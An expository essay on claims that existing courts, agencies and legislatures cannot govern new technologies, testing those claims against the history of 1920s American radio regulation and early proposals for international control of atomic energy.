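# Claims That Existing Institutions Cannot Govern a New Technology: The Record from Radio to AI

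## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

When a technology is new, someone usually argues that existing courts, agencies and legislatures cannot govern it. Legal writers have described the law as falling behind railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet in turn. It matters whether the argument is true because it usually comes with a recommendation, either to leave the technology alone or to create a new institution for it.

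Old institutions sometimes cope easily with a new technology. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2003) describes a 1955 case in which an English court had to decide when and where a contract is formed if one side accepts by telex, a machine that sent typed messages over a wire. Under earlier rulings, an acceptance by telephone took effect when and where the other side received it, while a posted acceptance followed a different rule. A telex was written like a letter but instantaneous like a call, so lawyers were right to say the law was unclear. The judges settled the question by applying the telephone rule.

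The United States Congress wrote rules specifically for digital home recording in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but they worked less well than what the court had done, even though the court was slow and lacked technical expertise. The Act put a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media so that copyright owners would earn something from perfect home copies. People then did most of their digital copying on personal computers and hard drives, and the Act became almost irrelevant.

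An *incapacity claim* is the claim that an institution's structure prevents it from governing a technology, however hard the people inside it try. The structural limit might be that a court has to wait for a lawsuit, a legislature has to assemble a majority, or a country's police have to stop at its border.

People often make two other statements alongside the claim that institutions cannot govern a technology. One is that government *should not* govern it, perhaps because rules would raise prices or restrict speech. That is a judgement about what is desirable, and it could be right even if regulators were able to do the job. The other is that government *has not* governed the technology yet. Inaction can come from lobbying, a crowded agenda, or a sensible decision to wait. Bennett Moses herself advises parliaments to "wait and see" before amending existing law, so that courts can try first.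 Peter French combines two of these ideas in his foreword to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), where he writes that society's institutions have been "unable or unwilling" to match the pace of technology. The difference matters because an election or a disaster may persuade an unwilling legislature to act, but it will still fail if it is also unable to govern the technology.

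### What courts, agencies and legislatures can do

Courts must decide the disputes people bring to them even when the law is unclear, so they end up answering questions about new technology by default. Much of what they apply is common law, which judges make case by case on matters such as property, contract and negligence. It is also general-purpose law, not written for any particular technology, so a person who carelessly injures another is liable whatever machine was involved. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Bennett Moses (2007) repeats the anecdote in *Recurring Dilemmas* in response to people who assume that no law applies to a new device.

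Judges extend old rules by analogy, asking what each rule was for. But they see one case at a time, usually after the harm, and mostly through evidence that the two sides select. They cannot set up a licensing system, and they do not ban technologies on their own initiative. Bennett Moses thinks they are weakest on "polycentric" problems, in which many competing variables have to be adjusted together. Safe design is one such problem, because a change that prevents one kind of accident may cause another, and lawsuits about single accidents are a poor way to find the balance.

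A legislature can do nearly anything its constitution allows. It can ban, subsidise, tax or license, and it can enact a whole scheme at once and apply it only to future conduct. But legislation is less flexible because its wording is binding. The Australian state of Victoria defined the fertility procedures in its 1995 Act by the transfer of an embryo, egg or sperm to "the body of a woman". If doctors learned to grow an embryo in an artificial womb, none of the Act would apply to them until Parliament amended it. Legislators also hear most from organised groups. Internet providers can lobby in advance because they know they will eventually carry a libel, but the people who will be libelled do not yet know it.

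An agency can act only within the powers that a legislature has given it over some field, such as medicines or aviation. It employs specialists, inspects, and makes binding rules through a procedure called rulemaking, so it can revise a technical standard without waiting for a new statute. Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, argued in 1982 that agencies would update old statutes too rarely, partly from attachment to the status quo and partly because of capture, in which the regulated industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He preferred to let judges revise outdated statutes, which would have greatly changed what judges do.

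### Three levels of the claim

"The law cannot handle this" can mean three things. It can mean that the *existing rules* are unfit because no statute or precedent gives a tolerable answer. It can mean that the *existing bodies* are unfit because courts, agencies or legislatures would fail even if they were free to write new rules. Or it can mean that the *system of separate states* is unfit because no country can control the technology alone and countries will not act together.

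Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, distinguish three kinds of legal uncertainty: whether and how existing law applies, whether it still achieves its aims, and which institution has the authority, competence and legitimacy to act. Only the third is about the institutions themselves. Adam Thierer makes a claim of this third kind in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*. He argues that Congress has failed to keep up, that the agencies to which it delegates are also overwhelmed, and that neither fact is likely to change. His remedy is soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that are not legally binding.

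The level matters most when a legislature responds to a technology by creating a new agency, as legislatures often have. The new agency is good evidence that the existing rules were inadequate, and perhaps the existing agencies too. People also cite it as proof that the old institutions failed, but the legislature is itself an existing institution, and it did its job by creating the agency. Anyone who proposes a new federal commission for robots, one of the proposals that Crootof and Ard cite, assumes that Congress can create one.

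A new statute should count as a success for the legislature only if it works. Otherwise, no claim that legislatures cannot govern a new technology could ever be true. The Audio Home Recording Act shows that a legislature can pass a law that does not work.

### Five reasons for expecting failure

**Speed.** Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is the scholar most closely associated with the *pacing problem*, the argument that technology changes faster than law can, so that rules are always out of date. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he says that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In his chapter in the 2011 book, he argues that computing power, DNA sequencing and internet connectivity have grown very fast, often exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts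 have become slower in recent decades. One of his examples is an American air-pollution statute in which Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard but also told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Enforcing the duties unaltered after an update would have been absurd.

The example is a good one, but it looks more like careless drafting than incapacity, since Congress had ordered the updates. A legislature could also enact all of Marchant's remedies, which are quicker rulemaking, expiry dates in statutes, compulsory reviews and specialist courts. Much of the pacing problem is therefore a claim about rules and procedures. Marchant is gloomier about the alternatives in his later work. In *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (2020), he concludes that no single best solution exists, only a mix of flawed tools.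 In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he recommends soft law for AI because it may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others".

Bennett Moses makes the more basic objection that people who say law fails to "keep up" usually do so "in the absence of any meaningful definition" of keeping up. Killing someone with a newly invented device is already murder, so the law has nothing to catch up on. The image of a race between law and technology is misleading, because a chip can double in power without raising any new legal question. She suggests measuring only how quickly lawmakers clarify or amend the law once a technology has made it unclear, misdirected or inadequate. Others have stayed vague. In early 2025, *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, in the magazine *Contingencies*, defined the problem as an "inordinate and unreasonable lag", which leaves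 open how much lag is reasonable. A workable legal answer would refute the argument from speed, even if it took years, as long as it arrived before the harm had grown too large or too costly to undo.

The *Collingridge dilemma*, often confused with this argument, concerns timing, and a faster legislature would still face it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set it out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could control it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, people and firms have built their lives and investments around it, and "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers cite the dilemma far more than the rest of his work, which is largely about ways round it. He recommended keeping several technical options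 open, preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to discover and reverse, and being wary of projects with long lead times, huge units and heavy fixed costs.

A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience, mainly in environmental, health and safety regulation. It concludes that history refutes the extreme version, in which adequate control is impossible, but that the tension is real. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, such as smoke from combustion, because they could measure what came out of a machine without understanding how it worked. Regulation also achieved something when it came late. The article cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls on an entrenched industry. Those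 figures are evidence against the second half of the dilemma, but they also show the harm done by delay. Regulators did worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend on how people choose to use a product, and with loosely defined fields, which the article says include nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

**Categories that do not fit.** Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types:

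- *A need for special laws.* Cars needed traffic rules, and some governments wanted to license fertility clinics.
- *Uncertainty.* In a Tennessee divorce, the trial judge treated a couple's frozen embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. The state's highest court later held that they were neither persons nor property.
- *Rules that cover too much or too little.* American disability law protected people with an existing impairment, but apparently not people whose genes merely put them at risk of one.
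- *Obsolescence.* Land ownership once reached up to the heavens, a harmless idea until balloons flew. In 1815 an English judge was already worrying that a balloonist would be trespassing on every field he crossed.

David Friedman's *Does Technology Require New Law?* describes three ways technology can affect legal rules. Technology can change how difficult or expensive a rule is to break or enforce, change the facts that justify the rule, or change facts the law took for granted, leaving its concepts without a clear meaning. The first category is useful because a clear, sensible rule that is still in force can fail when offenders become too numerous or too hard to find. Technology can also make enforcement easier, as search engines did by making some copying easier to detect.

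Friedman's account of software shows how a problem of legal categories can be resolved. Copyright protected "writings", and in 1908 the Supreme Court refused to count player-piano rolls as such, treating them as machine parts. Some courts later reasoned the same way about programs burned into chips. Others disagreed, and Congress settled the matter in 1980 by extending the copyright code to software. All four of Bennett Moses's types describe defects in rules, and each has an ordinary remedy in a ruling, an amendment, a repeal or a new statute. Wherever a court or legislature reaches a classification that people can plan around, the argument from categories fails to show that existing institutions cannot govern the technology.

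**Lack of expertise.** Judges and legislators are seldom engineers. Cross-examination can expose a biased or sloppy expert, but it does little to resolve an honest disagreement between two good ones. Bennett Moses thinks that people exaggerate the problem for courts, because judges usually understand the technology well enough and the hard part is the law. Legislators can draw on technical staff in government departments, and agencies can hire specialists. One can test the argument by asking why particular decisions went wrong. If officials had the technical facts right and the mistakes came from bad law or political pressure, lack of expertise was not the obstacle.

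**Borders.** When a technology connects people across borders, it may be unclear whose rules apply, and users may go where the rules are lax. Bennett Moses notes that railways raised the first problem long before the internet, and that patients travel abroad to avoid limits on fertility treatment. The usual reply is that most users go through an intermediary, such as a bank, exchange, platform or internet provider, with staff and assets that a court somewhere can reach. The argument from borders is wrong for a given technology if one country's pressure on such firms changes what people can do with it, including people who deal with suppliers abroad.

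**Stakes too high for trial and error.** Courts and legislatures mostly learn from things that have gone wrong. *Governing Wicked Problems* (Ruhl and Salzman, 2020) lists several marks of a "wicked" problem, including that every solution is a "one-shot operation", with no chance to learn by trial and error. If a single failure could be catastrophic, an institution that improves only after failures is unsuited to the job. Evidence against this claim would be institutions that acted before any disaster, or that learned enough from small failures to prevent large ones. Civil aviation, which meticulously tracks minor incidents, is an example of the latter.

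This is the hardest of the five to refute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses the early experiments in recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Research paused in the 1970s while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. Good governance may be the reason, but the article concedes that it may also have been luck. A few decades without a disaster cannot show which it was when the feared event was improbable to begin with.

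### Four verdicts and an invented case

One clear success by an existing institution refutes the claim that such institutions cannot govern a new technology, but one failure does not prove it, because the institution may have been unwilling, badly led or short of money. Who stood to gain from the claim does not affect whether it is true, though it may be a reason to examine the evidence more closely.

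A claim *held* if the institution had the power to act and seriously tried, but failed for the kind of reason the claimant gave. The claim *failed* if the institution brought the technology under roughly as much control as it has over comparable older activities. This does not require perfect obedience, since tax evasion persists and few people infer that states are by nature unable to collect taxes. A claim *held in part* if the institution solved some of the problems but not others, or solved them only after much of the predicted damage had occurred. It is *untested* if a new regime arrived before the existing institution had a real chance to govern the technology.

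Suppose that firms in an imaginary country start sending parcels along the pavements by robot, and a newspaper declares that the country's institutions cannot govern them. When a robot knocks a man down, he sues for negligence and wins under long-established rules. Then forty firms send so many robots down the same streets that nobody can walk there. Each firm operates its robots lawfully and carefully, so no single firm is to blame. Residents sue, and the judges try to divide the pavement fairly between the firms, but each ruling binds only the parties to the case, and the next firm to arrive upsets the balance. After two years the legislature gives the transport agency power to license a fixed number of robots per street, and the crowding ends. Meanwhile, some firms plan to steer their robots from a neighbouring country. Before any of them does so, the two governments sign a treaty creating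 a joint licensing office.

| What the claim calls unfit | Verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Held in part | Negligence law dealt with injuries, but no rule dealt with crowding |
| Courts, on crowding | Held | Judges tried to share out the pavement and could not do it case by case |
| The legislature | Failed | It passed a licensing law, and the law worked |
| Separate states | Untested | The joint office arrived before either country had to act alone |

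## Could courts have brought order to radio in the 1920s?

American broadcasting in the 1920s had much the same problem as the invented parcel robots. Each station operated lawfully, but there were so many that together they spoiled the service for everyone. Herbert Hoover, who was in charge of radio licences as Secretary of Commerce, argued in the magazine *Radio Broadcast* in January 1923 that he needed wider powers to meet emergencies without waiting for Congress each time. Twenty years later, the Supreme Court took it for granted that federal regulation had been essential. Yet in November 1926 a judge in Chicago had begun to deal with interference by extending ordinary property law, and fourteen weeks later Congress replaced the system he was working in.

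### How stations interfere

A transmitter sends out waves at a steady rate, its frequency, which engineers then measured in kilocycles (thousands of waves per second, now called kilohertz). Stephen Davis, the chief lawyer of Hoover's department, explained in *The Law of Radio Communication* (1927) that speech and music spread the signal by up to 5 kilocycles on each side, so a station needs a channel 10 kilocycles wide. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, which gives 96 channels if stations use both ends, and Canada needed some of them. On 1 January 1927 the United States had 671 broadcasting stations, about seven for every channel.

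In *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.*, James Wilkerson (1929), a federal judge in Chicago, described what listeners heard when stations interfered with each other: a whistle, two programmes at once, or a strong station completely drowning out a weaker one. A signal too faint to enjoy could still cause a whistle far beyond the area its station served, and a 5,000-watt station could at times make its channel useless to every other station in the country. Stations in the same city therefore needed well-separated frequencies, and those sharing a frequency had to be very far apart.

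### How the government lost control

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 with wireless telegraphy in mind, eight years before regular broadcasting began. The Act made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. But Congress wrote the operating conditions into the Act, and the chairman of the Senate's commerce committee explained that the Secretary would have to license those who applied.

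In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), the economist Thomas Hazlett counts 28 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. Hoover's department at first put them all on a single wavelength and left them to divide the broadcasting hours among themselves.

Hoover also refused licences when he thought the air was full. The Intercity Radio Company, which ran a wireless telegraph service from New York, sued after he turned it away. On 5 February 1923 the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia ruled against him. Van Orsdel (1923) wrote for the court in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* that the Secretary had to grant the licence, and that his only discretion was to choose the wavelength he thought would cause the least interference.

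In 1923 Hoover opened about 70 channels, and when they filled up he again stopped licensing newcomers, despite the court's ruling. Anyone who wanted to broadcast could buy an existing station, and the department would transfer the licence. The *Chicago Tribune* paid $50,000 for a station in 1924. Two stations in Washington that shared a wavelength agreed on their own hours, until one bought the other's time. Interference stayed tolerable, which weakened the case for a new statute. Hoover recalled that members of the congressional committees kept saying "it is working well, so why bother?"

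The arrangement broke down over a licence held by the Zenith Radio Corporation, based near Chicago. Zenith could broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if a General Electric station in Denver did not want the time. It broadcast at other hours on a different wavelength, and the government prosecuted it. On 16 April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge Wilkerson found for the company for reasons that had little to do with radio. Wilkerson (1926) held that Congress had given the Secretary no power to add regulations of his own and had set no standard for dividing hours between Zenith and General Electric. He also held that a judge may not stretch a criminal statute to punish conduct that it does not plainly cover.

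Hoover asked the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, for an opinion. Donovan replied on 8 July 1926 that the Secretary could not assign channels, fix hours or limit power. Hoover then stopped assigning wavelengths, and stations chose their own. By December some 75 new stations had opened and about as many had changed wavelength, according to a magazine report that Hazlett quotes, and listeners were complaining of squeals and whistles.

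Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the disorder grow so that Congress would have to act. The evidence is circumstantial. Hoover had ignored part of the Intercity ruling for three years when it suited him, and he could at least have asked broadcasters to keep their old assignments. But once he had Donovan's opinion, enforcing those assignments would have meant defying his own government's lawyer. Whether or not Hazlett is right, the interference of those months is poor evidence that courts could not control it. Two court rulings had helped cause it by holding Hoover to the statute, and no court had yet tried to stop it.

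### The Oak Leaves case

The *Tribune*'s station, WGN, had broadcast at 990 kilocycles since December 1925. It had more than 500,000 listeners, most of them in Chicago, according to Moultry's case summary, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc.* In September 1926 a rival, the Oak Leaves station, moved to a frequency within 50 kilocycles of WGN's. The *Tribune* sued in the Cook County court.

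WGN's owner argued that it had spent money and time building an audience, that the public had learned where to find WGN on the dial, and that the rival was damaging this goodwill, which was its business property. It said that stations within 100 miles of each other needed to be at least 50 kilocycles apart. The defendant answered that 40 was enough and that any remaining noise came from listeners' poor receivers. It also argued that nobody could own a wavelength and that the federal Act of 1912 had left state courts no say.

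Judge Francis Wilson had no precedent on radio, so he borrowed from older law. He drew on the rule that a trader can stop competitors from using a name that customers have come to recognise as his, and on the rights of riverside landowners to water. He also noted that stations already bought and sold wavelengths, and that Chicago's broadcasters kept a regular silent night so that people could tune in to distant stations. He concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in right", so the first station to use a frequency could keep newcomers off it. On 17 November he refused to lift a temporary injunction he had issued on 9 October, and ordered WGN's rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from WGN until a final hearing.

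The court issued a reasoned ruling about two months after the rival's move, using the same kind of analogy as the English judges in the telex case. Kruse (2011), in *From Free Privilege to Regulation*, traces the idea of private rights in the airwaves to the wireless companies before the First World War. Hazlett reports that the trade press welcomed the precedent and that other stations soon filed similar suits. Davis thought that a similar ruling from a higher court would protect broadcasters against "wavelength piracy". In his book, which he finished after Congress had acted, he still looked to the common law for answers to many of radio's legal questions.

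But this was one trial judge's interim order, and it bound only the parties. No appeal court had decided whether the property right existed, or whether state courts could enforce it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes a 1931 case in which a federal court struck down South Carolina's tax on radio sets because all radio communication was interstate. A tax differs greatly from a lawsuit between neighbouring stations, but the ruling suggests that a higher court might have taken the objection to state control seriously.

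### How many stations would have fitted?

If every court had followed Judge Wilson, stations in one area would have had to broadcast at least 50 kilocycles apart. The band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, so each area would have had room for 20 stations. The defendant's figure of 40 kilocycles would have raised the total only to 24.

*Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) describes evidence given to the Senate that Chicago alone had more than forty stations in early 1926. About half of them would have had to share hours, move away, sell or close. Under the first-come principle, the latecomers would have had to make way. If two stations had shared each frequency, about forty could have stayed, and stations in several cities already shared frequencies.

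A regulator would have faced the same limit on the number of stations. More could fit only if someone widened the band or listeners bought better receivers. Hazlett points out that in 1927 the new Federal Radio Commission, a specialist agency, adopted the same 50-kilocycle spacing for local stations that the judge had reached without engineers on his staff.

### Why did Congress take over?

On 8 December 1926, three weeks after the ruling, Congress passed a joint resolution that required anyone seeking a licence to waive all claims to own a wavelength. The Radio Act, which followed on 23 February 1927, created the Federal Radio Commission and allowed it to grant licences of up to three years if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act also required licensees to give up any claim to a frequency against the government. Broadcasters could therefore no longer gain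 ownership of frequencies through the courts, as Judge Wilson's ruling had made possible. Scholars still disagree about why Congress ruled this out.

Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the best-known explanation of why radio needed regulation in the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*. He wrote that nature limited the number of stations that could operate without interfering, so regulation was as vital to radio as traffic control was to the car. Frequencies were indeed scarce, but so is land, and scarcity shows only that somebody has to decide who gets what. Aitken (1994), in *Allocating the Spectrum*, distinguishes limits set by physics and equipment from the scarcity that arises when something is free and people want more of it than exists. Markets can deal with the second kind. The Court also got the history wrong in 1969, when it described frequencies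 before 1927 as "left entirely to the private sector". Hoover had assigned them until July 1926, and the disorder began when he stopped.

The economist Ronald Coase attacked Frankfurter's reasoning in 1959. A farmer cannot grow wheat on a field that someone else is using as a car park, but property rights and prices usually settle who gets the field, without a federal commission. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes a passage in which Coase lists possible users of a single frequency, including the police, a taxi company and an oil company. He thought this variety made prices especially useful. In his view, lawmakers had chosen licensing because they had never seriously considered the alternative.

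Coase's economic argument has held up better than his historical account. Congress knew about the market in frequencies that he thought it had overlooked. At Senate hearings in early 1926, Davis explained the trade in licences in detail. Senator James Couzens of Michigan understood him but disliked the trade, because anyone who bought the apparatus could control the situation.

Hazlett therefore argues that lawmakers knowingly took part in regulatory capture and that both sides benefited. Established broadcasters got protection from newcomers, and politicians and officials got influence over a powerful medium. His best evidence is the industry's list of demands. At a conference in November 1925, the broadcasters opposed new licences, further division of hours and any redistribution of channels. They also voted down a proposal to extend the band to 2,000 kilocycles, which would have widened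 it by about half. The new commission ordered stations back to their old assignments, discouraged them from sharing hours and, on 5 April 1927, declined to widen the band.

The commission's stated reason was the inconvenience to listeners, who would have needed new sets. Hazlett replies that listeners could have kept their old sets and heard an uncluttered band, or bought new ones and heard more stations, whereas closing stations left them no choice. He adds in *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90* that the commission soon forced about 200 stations off the air, most of them run by non-profit owners such as unions, universities and cities. Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in full in 1934, after watching the commission work for seven years. In a 2014 article, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, Hazlett argues that this decision is evidence of the outcomes Congress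 had wanted.

Hazlett's account is weaker on timing. He says that the Oak Leaves ruling spurred Congress to act before courts could establish property rights. Charlotte Twight objected that Congress had begun moving towards a law months earlier. In reply, Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, claimed only that the case "helped motivate" Congress, and argued that Twight's evidence supported him. Both positions have some merit, since the ruling may have made the matter urgent, but opposition to private ownership was older. In 1922 a conference on radio had resolved that radio was a public utility for the federal government to control (Radio Service Bulletin, 1922). In January 1926, ten months before Judge Wilson ruled, Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska was promoting a bill to make broadcasters disclaim any vested right to the airwaves.

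Moss and Fein take the senators' objections at face value. Radio frequencies were scarce, and radio looked like the most powerful political instrument yet invented. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas told the House in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, people could start new ones, but if it bought the broadcasting stations, there would be no room for more. A free market in frequencies would have stopped the interference, but it might have left a few owners in control of what Americans heard. Moss and Fein compare it to a market in votes, which would give votes to those who wanted them most and defeat the purpose of having them.

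Parts of the Radio Act fit this reading better than Hazlett's. Congress barred foreigners from holding licences, which left station owners with fewer potential buyers and so did nothing to enrich them. It also added special penalties for monopoly. The results fit this reading less well. At the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three national networks, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85% of night-time broadcasting power, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Moss and Fein accept that regulators favoured commercial broadcasters but reply that a disappointing result does not prove a selfish motive. They are right, but speeches in Congress do not prove an unselfish motive either, because the same senator could fear a radio trust and enjoy having influence over licences.

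Hazlett disagrees with Moss and Fein about lawmakers' motives, but they agree that at least some lawmakers knew property rights could deal with interference, and that Congress chose not to rely on them. That agreement matters more here than the dispute, because it makes the Radio Act weak evidence that courts had failed. If Moss and Fein are right, Congress wanted a say in who spoke to the public, which a first-come rule could not provide. A judge applying such a rule would decide who arrived first and have no reason to consider whether the same company owned another station nearby.

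### Would property rights have worked?

Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, doubts that a property system would have done as well as licensing. He argues that people who imagine such a system forget how differently radio waves travelled in the band then in use and how limited the equipment was. He concludes that property rights would have brought more radio to the cities but substantially reduced service in the countryside, leaving listeners worse off overall.

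Evidence from Wilkerson's 1929 case indicates how much interference could shrink a station's coverage. The commission had reserved the channel at 1,190 kilocycles for two Texas stations that took turns using it. With the channel to itself, a high-powered station could serve about 500,000 square miles. If any other station used the channel at the same time, that area fell to 17,000 or 18,000 square miles, less than 4% as much. People living far from a city depended on such clear channels.

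With about seven stations on the average channel, a first-come rule would have tended to give stations in several cities rights to the same frequency, each protected only near home. In theory, one station could have bought out the others and served the whole region. But any of them could have held out for a high price, and advertisers had more reason to pay for a city audience than for listeners on scattered farms. A court could have avoided this by defining the first station's right as national, but this would have silenced latecomers hundreds of miles away who had caused no trouble to anyone nearby.

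Courts could act against interference even over long distances. Wilkerson classed interference across state lines as a public nuisance, a very old legal category, and wrote that a court could restrain it by injunction. Deciding which city should have which channel, and at what power, was difficult because every choice affected the rest. This is a polycentric problem, the kind Bennett Moses thinks courts handle worst. The commission found it hard too. Its national plan, which gave eight clear channels to each of five zones, did not appear until August 1928, a year and a half after the Radio Act.

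Coase's supporters can point to later events. When he presented his proposal to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, the first question was whether it was "all a big joke". In 1994 the FCC began to auction licences, mainly for mobile services, and by early 2017 the auctions had raised about $115 billion. Many newer licences let the holder choose the technology and the service, and Hazlett credits this freedom with much of the growth of mobile data. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) used a rule of thumb to estimate that competitive bidding had averted about $17 billion in losses in the United States.

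The auctions show that prices can be used to choose between applicants for a frequency, an idea most communications experts of Coase's day thought absurd. They are much weaker evidence that judges could have brought order to radio, because an agency with powers from Congress decides what each licence covers before selling it. Hazlett, Porter and Smith say that policy has stopped well short of the property system Coase wanted. Hazlett (2024) recommends going further by selling broad "overlay" rights to the unused space around existing users, but that too would begin with the FCC. The auctions also came after seventy years of improvements in equipment, and they mostly concerned services whose customers pay a bill, unlike the farmer listening to a distant station in 1926. They don't resolve Couzens's concern either, since the same company might be the highest bidder for every station in a town.

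### The verdicts

The claim that existing rules could not govern radio was partly true. The Radio Act of 1912 could not control broadcasting once the Secretary of Commerce had lost the power to choose stations' wavelengths and hours. But courts could settle most other radio disputes under general law. They applied copyright law to a hotel that piped broadcasts into its rooms, libel law to a station that relayed a defamatory remark from New York, and unfair competition law to a station that described baseball games from a vantage point outside the ground.

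The claim that existing institutions could not govern radio was wrong about the Commerce Department itself. The department kept interference tolerable for about three years with several hundred stations on the air. When it lost control, it lacked the legal authority it needed, which Congress could have supplied.

The claim that existing institutions could not govern radio was also wrong about Congress, although Congress was slow. Lawmakers had introduced dozens of bills since 1921, and three had passed one house since 1923 but failed to become law. While Hoover's improvised system worked, lawmakers had little reason to hurry. Once it collapsed, they passed a law within eight months. The new commission brought the stations back under control, though that doesn't establish whether it gave the country a good choice of voices.

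The modest evidence available contradicts the claim that existing institutions could not govern radio between countries, since governments coordinated without a world authority. They had made treaties on radio before the First World War, and an international conference apportioned frequencies in 1927. The Federal Radio Commission left Canada six channels of its own and shared eleven more with it.

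Whether courts could have brought order to radio was never tested. Judge Wilson's order dealt with two stations in one city, and no higher court had time to approve or reject it. Harder cases would have followed, such as two stations that had each started first in their own city but interfered with each other at night, or a Chicago court telling twenty broadcasters to share or shut down. The arithmetic suggests that judges could have handled local crowding about as well as the commission did. Jackson's argument gives good reason to doubt that they would have maintained service for distant listeners. A few years of appeals would have tested both expectations, but Congress acted fourteen weeks after Wilson's order.

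## Did atomic energy need institutions that did not exist?

Governments could divide radio frequencies by treaty because interference hurt every country. A ban on atomic bombs was harder to trust, since a country that cheated in secret could threaten every country that complied. In 1946 a group of American experts concluded that inspecting national atomic programs could not prevent atomic war, and that an international body had to own the dangerous materials and plants. A decade later the American power industry claimed that ordinary liability law and private insurance could not handle the risk of a reactor accident.

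### Why did the experts reject inspection?

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) made the first claim in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the State Department committee that asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it. The consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. They first tried to design a system of inspection, but unanimously gave up.

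A bomb needs either uranium enriched in its rare isotope 235 or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. Nuclear power uses much the same mines, plants and skills. A country that had promised not to build bombs could therefore legally do most of the work towards one, and an inspector would have to find out what the country intended.

The consultants thought this was hopeless in practice. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors to keep track of scientists as well as instruments and accounts. Able people would not want dreary police work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise a factory built on a new principle. Worse, each country would suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme first.

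The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would no longer need to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The plan depended on the fact that nobody could make bombs or atomic power on a large scale without uranium.

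The Authority could not defend a plant against the country it stood in, so they also proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country seized those on its soil, the others could seize theirs and would not fall behind.

The reasoning about detection is persuasive, but two parts of the plan were weak. Countries and private firms were to run the safer power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to turn into bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such denaturing is not technically possible. Spreading the plants would also have put the means of making a bomb in countries that had none.

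### How did the plan fail?

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for long debate, so under his plan no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

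Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this survey a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what uranium the Soviet Union had and then withdraw, having given up very little.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). The vote could not put the plan into effect,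 because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

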